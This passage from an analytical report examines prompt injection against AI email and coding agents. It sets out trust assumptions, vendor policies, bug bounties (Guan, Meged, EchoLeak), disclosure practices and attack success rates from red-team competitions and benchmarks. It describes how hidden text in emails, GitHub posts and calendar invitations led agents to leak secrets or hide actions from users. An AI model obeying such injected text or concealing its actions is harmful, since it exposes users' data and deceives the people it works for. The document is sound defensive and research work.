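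In contract terms, robust safety drops plain safety's assumption that nobody interferes. Gordon and Jeffrey check the honest parties' programs against typing rules, which restrict what kind of data may go where. They think it may be reasonable to assume that honest parties follow these rules, but "it is imprudent to assume the same of the opponent". They therefore include a type for untrusted data that any opponent's program satisfies automatically, so the rules exclude no attacker.

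Gordon and Jeffrey's method still makes some assumptions about an attacker's access. "Any opponent" means any opponent someone could write in the spi-calculus, the small programming language they use. Such an opponent can intercept, alter and replay messages but cannot decrypt one without the key, so the method does not cover weaknesses in the encryption algorithm.

*Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) applies robust safety to web programmers' problem of sharing data with other people's scripts without letting those scripts corrupt it. A programmer can keep a memory cell private and hand out only a small function that returns its current contents. Programmers call such a function an *object capability* because holding it gives the power to do one particular thing. According to *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025), object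 capabilities make secure programs possible but cannot by themselves guarantee that any particular program is secure. That guarantee requires a proof about the program.

Swasey and colleagues supply a method for such proofs. They call a value *low* if no code can use it to get direct access to private memory. Their theorem, which they checked with the proof assistant Coq, guarantees that if a programmer proves a piece of code returns only low values, the code's internal checks never fail, whatever untrusted code runs around it. In their simplest example, a private cell always contains 2, and outside scripts receive a function that reads it. No script can make the check "this cell contains 2" fail. The proof must show that the cell's contents are low, because if the cell held a direct reference to other private memory, the function would expose that reference.

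The theorem places few restrictions on untrusted code. The code may not contain its own internal checks, since it could then fail one, and it may not name memory addresses directly. It may still crash the program or leave it stuck.

### Threats that engineers leave out

One objection to the test is that engineers rightly assume away some attackers. Someone who owns the data centre can defeat any safeguard in the mail assistant, so a contract that covered this attacker would guarantee nothing. Datta and colleagues assume that a file system's administrator is trustworthy. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents and sets out its trust assumptions in a separate section. Sequeira and Iqbal trust the agent's software, its standing instructions, the model and the user, and they assume that nobody tampers with content on its way to the agent.

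Most of these assumptions pass the test, which allows an assumption about an attacker as long as someone identifiable can do something to uphold it. A hosting company controls who enters its data centre and signs an agreement with its customers, and the mail provider and the integrator can protect messages in transit.

A sensible assumption can still fail this test. Engineers assume that nobody can decrypt a message without the key because many capable people have tried to break the common algorithms and failed. But no party can make that assumption true, and if an adversary had secretly found a way to decrypt messages, perhaps no one would notice. The test only identifies who could answer for an assumption, not how likely the assumption is to be true. "No email tries to steer the assistant" does badly on both counts, because nobody can answer for it and investigators have already found emails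 that do.

Sequeira and Iqbal also exclude attacks that change only what the agent tells the user, such as a false summary or a phishing link in its reply. This is a reasonable limit for a defence that works by blocking tool calls. But Barracuda found real emails containing hidden text meant to distort an inbox summary, so an integrator who adopted the defence would need something else to cover false summaries.

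An assumption that nobody can discharge can still be useful as a warning. If a developer states that the model's guarantee assumes harmless email, an integrator can respond by removing the assistant's ability to send messages. Datta and colleagues make a similar point about design. They treat an interface's failure to preserve an assumed property as a useful "red-flag", although it does not prove that an attack exists, since another proof may do without the assumption. Warnings are more useful to integrators, who can redesign the product, than to users who find them in the terms of service and can do little except stop using the assistant.

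Requirements engineers, who work out what a planned system has to do, have a practice for writing down assumptions about trust. Haley, Laney and colleagues observe in *The effect of trust assumptions on the elaboration of security requirements* (2004) that analysts often assume that parts of a system, including the people in it, are trustworthy. They call these *trust assumptions* and use them to limit the scope of an analysis and to document the decisions made along the way. They tried the approach on software for the Secure Electronic Transaction specification. In *Using trust assumptions with security requirements* (2005), they point out that implicit trust assumptions affect the analysis just as explicit ones do. By 2008 their method also included a *satisfaction argument*, which shows that the system as described meets its security requirements.

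A list of this kind for the mail assistant could include these entries:

| Trust assumption | Kind | Who can make it true, or check it and act |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator's staff put nothing hostile in the standing instructions | Conduct | Integrator |
| Strangers can write to the inbox but not to the contact list | Access | Mail provider and integrator |
| Nobody alters messages on their way to the assistant | Access | Mail provider and integrator |
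| Nobody can decrypt messages without the key | Access | Nobody, but the evidence for it is strong |
| No email tries to steer the assistant | Conduct | Nobody, and known attacks contradict it |

The list of assumptions shows the integrator which commitments to obtain. Writing "we trust the mail provider" does not bind the provider, which may never see the list. If no party is named beside an assumption, the safety case has to support that assumption with evidence.

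### Why text is harder to confine than code

The access assumption for the mail assistant is fairly easy to make true, but it gives much less protection than the one in the homework example. The students there could also send messages to a trusted program, and Garg and colleagues even let them forge the sender's name. But the teacher's program reads only a student number and a permission from each message, so any message can at most give a student access to that student's own file.

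When a language model takes the teacher's place, a stranger can only deliver a message, but the model's next decision depends on everything in its input. The message can influence which tool the model calls, what it puts in the call and what it tells the user, so the stranger can influence every action the assistant has permission to take. The integrator may know exactly who can write to the inbox but little about what a message can cause.

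The homework proof also needed facts about the trusted program, which the researchers got by analysing its few lines of code. Nobody can currently analyse the billions of numbers inside a large language model to prove that it will never propose an address found in an email. Sequeira and Iqbal make the related point that agents can combine their tools in ways no developer planned. For example, an email agent that can forward and delete messages could forward one and then delete it to hide the evidence.

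One difficulty is that the theory separates data from code. Garg and colleagues' language does not allow programs to be passed as data, a feature they left for future work. SoS-VO's *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, a description of a follow-up research project, describes the earlier theory as covering adversaries who can supply data but not code. The logic in *System M* (2015) does cover trusted programs that run an adversary's code, if they take adequate precautions, and its main result is a variant of robust safety. An email is hard to classify because it is data to the mail program but can work like code when a model reads it. Swasey and colleagues can treat a plain number as harmless because nobody can extract private memory from it. Nobody can extract private memory from an email's text either, but the text can still redirect the component that reads it.

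The theory becomes useful again if the integrator moves the boundary. Sequeira and Iqbal trust the model at first but assume that an attacker may compromise it while it works. An integrator can go further and treat the model as part of the attacker once it has read a stranger's text. The attacker then acts through the assistant's tools, so any property that all the tools preserve will hold whatever the email says and whatever the model decides. If the only tool that sends mail rejects addresses the user has not named, the assistant cannot forward the inbox to a stranger. The guarantee assumes nothing about how strangers behave, and the integrator can answer for the tools.

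However, such a guarantee covers only what the tools can enforce. Datta and colleagues note that interfaces can reliably guarantee only that something bad never happens, so no restriction on the tools can ensure that the assistant gets its work done, and a hostile email may stop it. The model could also act within its permissions and still send the wrong document to a colleague the user named, or report that a fraudulent invoice is genuine.

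## Who says they assume what about third-party content

The mail assistant's contracts in the last two sections are invented examples. Real companies publish a good deal about third-party content, in specifications for their models, security posts and industry briefs. Nobody wrote these documents as assume-guarantee contracts or checked that they fit together, but a reader can sort their statements by what each one commits a company to:

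- A *guarantee* commits the company to a result.
- An *aim* describes a result the company is working towards and may not reach.
- An *assumption* relies on somebody else to do something.
- A *disclaimer* sets out what the company will not answer for.

A statement's grammar doesn't reliably show whether it is a guarantee. When OpenAI writes that its assistant "must" do something, it is instructing the model, and a customer learns only what OpenAI is trying to achieve.

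### OpenAI's ranking of instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI updated that December, ranks instructions by their source. From highest to lowest, the ranks are OpenAI's fixed rules, messages that OpenAI adds, the integrator's instructions (OpenAI calls the integrator the "developer"), the user's instructions, and guidelines that context can override. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool outputs, quoted text, anything marked as untrusted, and the model's own earlier messages. The model should ignore instructions at this level unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them.

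Putting the model's own messages at the bottom is sensible, because otherwise a hostile email could get the model to write an instruction into its notes, and the model might later obey the note as though it came from someone it works for.

OpenAI therefore does not assume that email is harmless, but it does assume that the integrator labels text properly. It counts an instruction in the unquoted plain text of a user message as the user's own, and it describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If the mail assistant's software builds a user message by joining "Summarise this email:" to the email's text, with no quotation marks or other marking, the Model Spec read literally gives the sender the same authority as the user. A well-trained model would probably recognise the mistake, but the ranking itself would no longer protect the user. The integrator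 can prevent this and make the assumption true by delivering emails as tool outputs or marking them as untrusted.

The exception for delegated authority is harder to manage. A programmer who asks an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page is reasonably giving the page's author some authority. The criminals behind the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found were counting on such requests. Vague requests cause similar trouble. In a March 2026 post about the Model Spec, OpenAI explains that its ranking also covers instructions that leave out details, which the model has to fill in while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. If a user says "Deal with my inbox", for example, the model has to decide which requests in the emails the user would want carried out.

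OpenAI states that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, so the rule about untrusted text is an aim. The same document uses firmer language about privacy. OpenAI writes that it is "committed" to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI, and lists this among principles that apply to every deployment. For models misled by malicious instructions on a website, OpenAI's remedy is that the model should follow its ranking of instructions carefully and ask clarifying questions. If a model obeyed such instructions and forwarded a user's inbox, that would clearly be a privacy failure, but it is hard to say whether OpenAI would regard it as a broken commitment or as a model that had not yet learned the rule.

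OpenAI describes the Model Spec as one part of a strategy that also includes testing, monitoring and usage policies. The usage policies set out how OpenAI expects people to use its products. A stranger whose email one of its models reads isn't using those products, at least in the ordinary sense.

### Anthropic's preference for judgement

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, dated 21 January 2026, plays a similar role for the company's general-access Claude models. It names three principals: Anthropic, operators (its word for integrators) and users. It classes documents, search results and tool outputs as "conversational inputs". Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information, not as instructions from a principal, even when a principal has supplied them. In Anthropic's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but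 should take into account that the email contains them when it works out what its principals want.

Anthropic's rule is looser than OpenAI's. Suppose the user asks the assistant to return a signed form to a supplier, and the supplier's latest email asks for the form to go to a colleague instead. Under Anthropic's wording, Claude may weigh that request as evidence of how to do what the user asked, as a good secretary would, but a fraudster could send the same email. Under OpenAI's wording, the request has no authority, although the model could still mention it to the user.

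Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules because judgement can handle new situations, but it acknowledges that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate, and that rules make violations easier to identify. It also writes that rules make most sense where, among other things, "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Email from strangers looks like such a case. An investigator who finds that an OpenAI model acted on an instruction with no authority can say that the model broke the rule, but with Claude the investigator may have to argue about whether the model's judgement was reasonable.

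The constitution also contains an assumption about tool providers. Claude might reasonably trust the outputs of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, while being sceptical of unreliable websites. This works for a compiler, because its makers determine most of what it prints. But a well-made mail connector can still deliver a hostile email, because its quality doesn't affect what the sender wrote.

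Anthropic warns in the constitution's preface that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, so the rule about conversational inputs is also an aim. But Anthropic promises to be open about the ways Claude falls short, for example in the system cards it publishes about its models. This promise is closer to a guarantee than anything the constitution contains about email, because it concerns Anthropic's own conduct.

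Anthropic calls itself "ultimately responsible for Claude". Operators must accept its usage policies, and in doing so they take responsibility for ensuring that people use Claude appropriately on their platforms. This doesn't settle who is responsible if a sensibly configured assistant obeys a hostile email. The operator has used Claude appropriately, and Anthropic has trained it towards a stated aim that it never promised to reach. Both could say, with some justification, that they had done their part.

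### Microsoft and the user's consent

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a post from July 2025, Microsoft writes mainly as an integrator, with products that include Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of language models and says it designs its systems so that even successful injections will not lead to security impacts for customers.

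On its own, that would be an ambitious guarantee, but the rest of the post qualifies it. Microsoft does make guarantees about particular routes by which data could leave the system. After an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported that images in the model's replies could carry data to an attacker, Microsoft blocked that route by design, so the fix does not depend on the model's behaviour. It then looked for variants and blocked others, including certain untrusted links.

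Elsewhere Microsoft relies on its customers. Copilot can read what its user can read, so a company that wants to keep some files away from it has to label them or set a policy. When Microsoft cannot sufficiently detect or prevent a harmful effect, it relies on the user's explicit consent to the action. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft a message, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

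Asking for consent works much better against some attacks than others. If a hostile email makes the assistant address a message to a stranger, the user can see the unfamiliar address before approving it. If the email makes the assistant put a false payment detail into a summary, as in Barracuda's invoice example, the assistant never asks for approval. A user can also approve a message to the right person without noticing that the assistant has attached the wrong file. The user sees the proposed action, usually without the text that led to it.

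### Tool providers and the Model Context Protocol

These documents mostly describe tool providers as a risk that other parties have to manage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* is an issue brief that cites sources as recent as May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, so the brief is close to an industry position. In a short passage on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it explains that such standards include controls that let users permit or restrict an agent's access to particular tools for each task, and grant one-time access to sensitive information. It cautions that security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees alone".

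In contract terms, the protocol assumes that the integrator will build the consent controls properly and that the user will use them carefully. Neither assumption covers the text that a server returns. When the mail assistant's user approves the mail connector, this lets in every email the connector will fetch, including emails that strangers haven't written yet. Asking for approval before each email would be more precise, but the user would have to read the email to decide, which would leave little reason to use the assistant.

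The Forum reports that some developers steer users towards directories of tools they have vetted but still let users and companies add their own. Vetting can give an integrator someone to hold responsible for a connector, which would help because Ox Security found that nearly a third of MCP servers had no identifiable owner. However, vetting a connector does not cover its contents, and the Forum warns that an agent may inherit weaknesses from its tools that are unknown to the AI developer.

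### Shared responsibility

The Forum's main claim is that agent security is a shared responsibility. The phrase is familiar from cloud computing, where the provider secures the machines and the customer secures what it runs on them. That division works fairly well because it is reasonably clear and both sides accept it in an agreement.

For agents, the brief divides the work among five kinds of actor. Developers can anticipate how others will use their models, help with downstream safeguards, and continue working on defences against prompt injection. Deployers (called integrators in this report) can isolate the agent, give it as few permissions as possible, check its inputs and outputs, and keep logs. Users decide what to use an agent for, and the damage from a failure grows with the permissions they have granted. The brief defines tool providers but gives them no task. Its "third party entities",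 such as merchants and websites, may be able to detect what authority an agent has. They seem to be reputable businesses, a description that does not fit someone who writes a hostile page.

Most of these descriptions use the verb "can", so the brief is a useful list of what each party is able to do. It also recommends that guidance match the layers each actor directly controls, which is close to the test of who can make an assumption true. But the brief doesn't commit any party to doing these things, so a party could ignore all of it without going back on anything it had said.

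The table lists the main statements by party.

| Party | Published position on third-party content | Kind | Who it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI: instructions in it have no authority unless someone delegates it. Anthropic: instructions in it are information | Aim | The developer's own training, and an integrator who labels text correctly |
| Integrator | Microsoft: successful injections will not harm customers | Guarantee for routes it has blocked, otherwise an aim | Microsoft, customers who set access, and users who approve actions |
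| Tool provider | Frontier Model Forum: part of the shared responsibility, with no stated task | Others' assumption that tools behave | Integrators and users who choose tools |
| User | Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum: grants permissions and approves actions | Others' assumption about the user | The user, who may not see the content |
| Content author | None | None | Nobody |

None of the companies makes the mistake of the invented contract in which the developer assumed that no email tries to steer the model. They expect hostile text. They have avoided the false assumption by promising less, and part of what they leave unpromised passes to the user, who did not write any of these documents. (Statutes can override what the parties write, as a later section explains.)

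### Three bounties and no advisory

Reported flaws show more clearly how vendors apply these positions. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects, and its Actions service runs automated jobs in response to events in a project. Vendors supply AI agents for these jobs, for example to review each *pull request* (a proposed change to the code) or to sort incoming bug reports. On a public project, strangers can submit either. The agent often works in an environment that also holds *secrets*, such as keys to other services.

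SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes work by the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. They found that hostile text in GitHub posts could make Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent reveal secrets. The stolen data came out through GitHub itself, so the attacker needed no outside infrastructure, as Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out. All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid Guan, but described the problem differently.

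Anthropic treated the attack Guan reported as a serious vulnerability. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, it received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the technique could also steal more sensitive credentials. After Guan confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It paid him $100, which is oddly low for that score, blocked one of the agent's tools, and updated the security considerations in its documentation. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle with different text, because an agent that only reviews code still had more tools than it needed. He had not attempted a full bypass after the fix.

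**Google** paid $1,337 and added further warnings to the agent's standing instructions. In the terms used above, this strengthened an aim but did not change the agent's permissions. Guan similarly objected that the agent kept the same tools, so a stranger who got past the new warnings could do as much as before.

**GitHub** at first called the Copilot finding a known issue that it could not reproduce. It later paid $500, said the work had "sparked some great internal discussions", and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. This wording describes an accepted design risk and does not commit GitHub to fixing it.

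None of the vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Many projects keep using a fixed version of each tool, and security teams run scanners that look for versions with a listed vulnerability. The Next Web reports Guan's concern that people on older versions may never learn they are exposed. Anthropic did change its documentation, so "kept quiet" is a little harsh in its case, but few people reread the documentation for a tool they have already installed.

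### Why EchoLeak received a CVE

In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider use an email to extract data the user could access. Guan exploited the same underlying weakness. In both cases, a stranger's text misdirected a model that had access to something valuable.

Microsoft's published criterion explains its decision on EchoLeak. In its July 2025 post, Microsoft writes that a prompt injection is not necessarily a vulnerability, because any text given to a model is meant to influence its output. It becomes a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or actions the user did not intend. EchoLeak meets this criterion, and so do all three of Guan's findings, each of which exposed secrets. Yet GitHub, which Microsoft owns, treated its own case as a limitation and issued no CVE. GitHub may have its own process,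 but the two decisions are difficult to reconcile.

If a vendor had to choose, it would make more sense to assign identifiers the other way round. Microsoft hosts Copilot in Microsoft 365 and can change it for all customers at once. The coding agents run in thousands of separate projects whose owners decide when to update, so those owners need a public notice much more.

The Next Web partly defends the vendors on the grounds that no established framework exists for disclosing flaws in AI agents. A patch removes a conventional bug, but the mitigations for prompt injection are partial, so a vendor might reasonably be unsure which version to list as fixed. However, The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a version-control system, had three CVEs for flaws that let attackers insert harmful code through the projects it processed. Vendors can evidently use the CVE system for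 some flaws in AI products. This may be easier when the fault is in ordinary software than when the product acted on malicious content it read.

### A restriction that the software did not enforce

Later in 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds AI agents for security testing, tested the claim that customers can protect themselves by choosing permissions. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he attacked coding agents in the vendors' own projects, using the settings the vendors ship or recommend.

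Meged found several flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code Action, a different product from the one Guan had reported. Microsoft's threat intelligence team separately found that Claude Code Action could expose secrets when it processed untrusted content. Anthropic paid for each of Meged's findings and patched it, and he says he learned from each patch where to look next. By the last round he was recovering secrets despite all the earlier fixes and leaving no obvious trace. He objects that paying for bypasses one by one lets a vendor consider each case closed while the design that produces them stays the same, though he does not call the patches lazy.

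Meged's explanation of the flaws fits the theory of contracts well. An agent's software might approve a command because it only reads data, and a later stage might publish the command's output because publishing is the default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged told Help Net Security. In contract terms, the approval stage guarantees that the command changes nothing, while the publishing stage assumes that its input is safe to make public. The guarantee does not imply the assumption, so the assumption remains undischarged, even though both stages are in one company's product and discharging it required no promise from a stranger.

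Google's case fits the argument about permissions less well. Meged tested Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, with the security settings that Google's documentation recommends for jobs that process untrusted input. The operator had set a restriction, but the software failed to enforce it when it ran the command. Google published the finding as part of an advisory titled "Update to the Trust Model", which had the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Meged approves of the title because it presents the problem as one of design. But it could also suggest that customers had misunderstood whom to trust, when the customer here had made the right choice.

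Meged found that when stages of an OpenAI Codex CLI job shared files, one stage could leave something behind that the next trusted, because OpenAI's list of protected locations was incomplete. He says some vendors have shipped meaningful improvements since his reports. His company sells security testing, so he has an interest in the problem looking widespread, but Google's advisory and Anthropic's payments are good evidence that the findings were real.

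### Who chose the permissions?

Vendors have two reasonable arguments for leaving much of the risk with their customers. The first is that no complete fix exists. Microsoft calls the risk inherent, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is not a vendor, also doubts that there will ever be a complete fix. The second is that the integrator and the user decide what the assistant can access. The Frontier Model Forum explains that the same injection might do little damage through an agent with narrow permissions and a great deal through one that can read stored passwords. A developer cannot know whether its model will summarise newsletters or handle payroll. The Forum adds that restrictions make agents less useful, and that some users are better able than others to weigh the risk.

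Guan and Meged largely accept the first part. Guan told SecurityWeek that the injection in his attacks "is not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process". Meged calls the injection "just the delivery mechanism". They object to what the vendors built around the model, including tools the job didn't need, secrets the agent could reach, and checks that later stages never repeated. The vendors can fix all of these without solving prompt injection, and neither Guan nor Meged demands a model that never falls for hostile text.

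Critics reply to the second part that the people who supposedly accept the risk cannot see it. In the Copilot case, a developer had to assign the bug report to the agent, which looks like consent, but GitHub does not display the part of the report that contained the hostile text. A developer who read the whole page would have seen nothing wrong. The other two agents started automatically when the stranger posted, so nobody else had to do anything. The problem also occurs outside coding. The Next Web mentions a January 2026 demonstration by Miggo Security that used hidden instructions in calendar invitations to manipulate Google's Gemini.

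The Forum notes that people may click through approval requests without reading them, and that some forms of human approval could create the "illusion of oversight". An assumption about the user is better than one about strangers because it is tied to a named person, but that person also has to be able to check it. A user who can see neither the hidden text nor the agent's reasons is badly placed to do so.

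Integrators are in a stronger position than users because they can read the documentation, restrict tools and test the result. But most will start from the vendor's default settings. The Next Web cites research by the security company Zenity Labs, which found that most frameworks for building agents lack appropriate guardrails, so the companies that deploy them have to manage the risk. A small project that installs a vendor's agent with its default settings has in some sense chosen the permissions. The owner probably believed that the vendor had already chosen sensible ones, while the vendor expected the owner to tighten them, as in the careless contracts described earlier.

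A vendor could break this circle without promising anything about strangers or its model. It could ship the agent with only the tools its job requires, guarantee that the software enforces any restriction the integrator sets, and commit to publishing an advisory when that guarantee fails. Google published an advisory for the flaw Meged found in Gemini CLI but none for Guan's finding. An integrator could rely on firm commitments like these even if the model obeyed every hostile message it read, but they would not protect the user from a false summary.

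## Whether a model can promise to resist instructions in content

Many integrators would like a promise about the model as well as its tools, since an assistant that resisted every injection would need fewer restrictions. Developers publish low attack success rates, but these are easy to overinterpret, partly because "resists prompt injection" can mean three different things.

### Three promises in one phrase

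- *Resistance*: the model does not obey instructions in third-party content.
- *Authorisation*: the system takes no action that its principals did not authorise.
- *Judgement*: third-party content does not improperly influence the model's conclusions.

A system can keep one of these promises and break another. Suppose the mail assistant's model follows instructions in a hostile email and proposes to forward the inbox, but the software blocks the forwarding. The model has broken the resistance promise, but the system has kept the authorisation promise.

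*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions. It compares an agent to a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. An agent should preserve the user's intent as a correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code. *Instruction integrity* requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, and *data flow integrity* requires that private data not reach destinations where it does not belong. The paper uses an example to show why both are needed. A user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate, and hostile text in a log file makes the agent add passwords and keys to the report. A check on the action and the recipient would find nothing wrong, because the user did ask for an email to that teammate.

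Their third property, *judgement integrity*, corresponds to the judgement promise. (A fourth covers malicious tools.) Three hard cases show how the promises come apart.

| Case | Resistance, read literally | Authorisation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page tells the reader to click a link that the task requires | Broken, although clicking is right | Kept | Kept |
| The user asks the assistant to follow a document | Broken, although the user asked for it | Kept while the steps stay within what the user meant | Kept if the assistant notices steps that don't belong |
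| A planted review gives no instruction and only lies | Kept | Kept if the user authorised the purchase | Broken if the lie changes the choice |

A user might ask the assistant to register for a conference, and the organiser's page might say "click below to confirm your place". A useful assistant would follow that instruction. A user might also forward a supplier's guide and ask the assistant to complete the steps. When a user delegates trust to a document, as in "follow this recipe", Qu and colleagues treat actions that come from the document as authorised within the delegated scope. Filling in the supplier's tax form is presumably within scope and sending the supplier a contact list presumably isn't, but users rarely write the scope down.

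A more sensible resistance promise is that the model acts on an instruction in content only when a principal's request calls for it. This gives the right answer in both cases. But the model reads the page before deciding what the request calls for, and the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found exploited this. A model that paid the $3 might have known it was working for the user but been wrong about what the user's task required. So against a careful attacker, the resistance promise depends on the judgement promise.

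The judgement promise is the hardest to state. Qu and colleagues write J(q, d) for the agent's decision, where q is the user's request and d is the untrusted material that the agent has to read. An attacker alters the material by adding δ. The addition is *task-irrelevant* if it does not change the true answer that a correct reasoner would give. Judgement integrity requires, for every such addition,

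J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

This works well for flattery. If a user asks for the best kettle and a seller adds "experts everywhere admire this kettle" to the product page, the ranking should not change, because the added sentence does not make the kettle any better.

The definition works less well for the planted review. Suppose someone falsely writes that a rival kettle caught fire. If "the true answer" means the truth about kettles, the ranking should again stay the same, because the rival is as good as before. But a careful person who read that review would probably avoid the rival, so this reading demands too much of the agent, which would have to recognise a lie that it may have no means of checking. If "the true answer" instead means the best answer that someone could reach from the text, the lie counts as evidence and the agent may act on it, which allows the attack.

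Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection that judgement integrity is vague, and reply that naming the gap is useful because existing defences neglect it. Their review supports this, since none of the eleven defences they examined guarantees judgement integrity and only five give partial protection. An integrator can keep untrusted text away from the step that chooses which tool to use, though this makes the system somewhat less useful. But an assistant whose job is to compare reviews has to read them.

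### 464 people against 13 models

Most published measurements test the resistance promise, usually by checking whether the agent took a particular harmful action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with government institutes and several AI developers, including some whose models were tested.

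In each scenario, a participant wrote content for an AI agent to read. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant tries to make the assistant mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if software confirmed the harmful action and a language model classified the agent's reply as hiding that action from the user.

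The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, attackers succeeded at least once in 13 against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

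The differences between models were probably real, because participants did not know which model they were attacking and most models faced a similar number of people. Developers' training methods seemed to matter more than general ability, because the correlation between attack success and scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant.

Several features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger who emails the mail assistant has neither advantage. The organisers asked providers to turn off the filters that normally screen inputs and outputs, and ran most models without the extra reasoning step that some can use. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are within a single turn.

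These rates count only attacks that the agent also concealed, so they understate how often the models obeyed. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in about 1% to 3% of attempts, though their replies often revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate. Participants also had limited time and usually lacked an automated attacker built for the purpose, so a determined criminal might do better.

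### Newer models

The competition tested models from 2025, and the lowest attack success rates have dropped since then. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on the first attempt 0.2% of the time and within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. They succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, barely below the 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

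In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results. The tracker draws its attacks from public competitions and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest failure rate, 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, failed 94.3% of the time. Opus 5's July figure of 2.0% is lower than Argon's, so either the test changed or the tracker did not use that result.

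OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a stronger automated attacker that it trained because its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests (*GPT-Red*, 2026). According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the instructions, but on 3.77% of indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which imply failure rates of 0.01% on direct attacks and 2.87% on indirect ones. Cross writes for a small news site, and the two models' results are comparable only if OpenAI kept the test the same. But both models failed far more often on indirect attacks than on direct ones.

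A model's resistance to instructions in content also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

| Model | Who attacked, and where | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
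| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | 15 | 20.0% |
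| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average per attempt | 2.87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker, December 2026 | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker, December 2026 | 15 | 94.3% |

The last column doesn't reliably rank the models. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with very different rates, and both may be correct. Developers also differ in how much they test. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested injection in four settings and OpenAI in one, using known attacks, while Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A developer that tests more settings has more chances to report a bad result.

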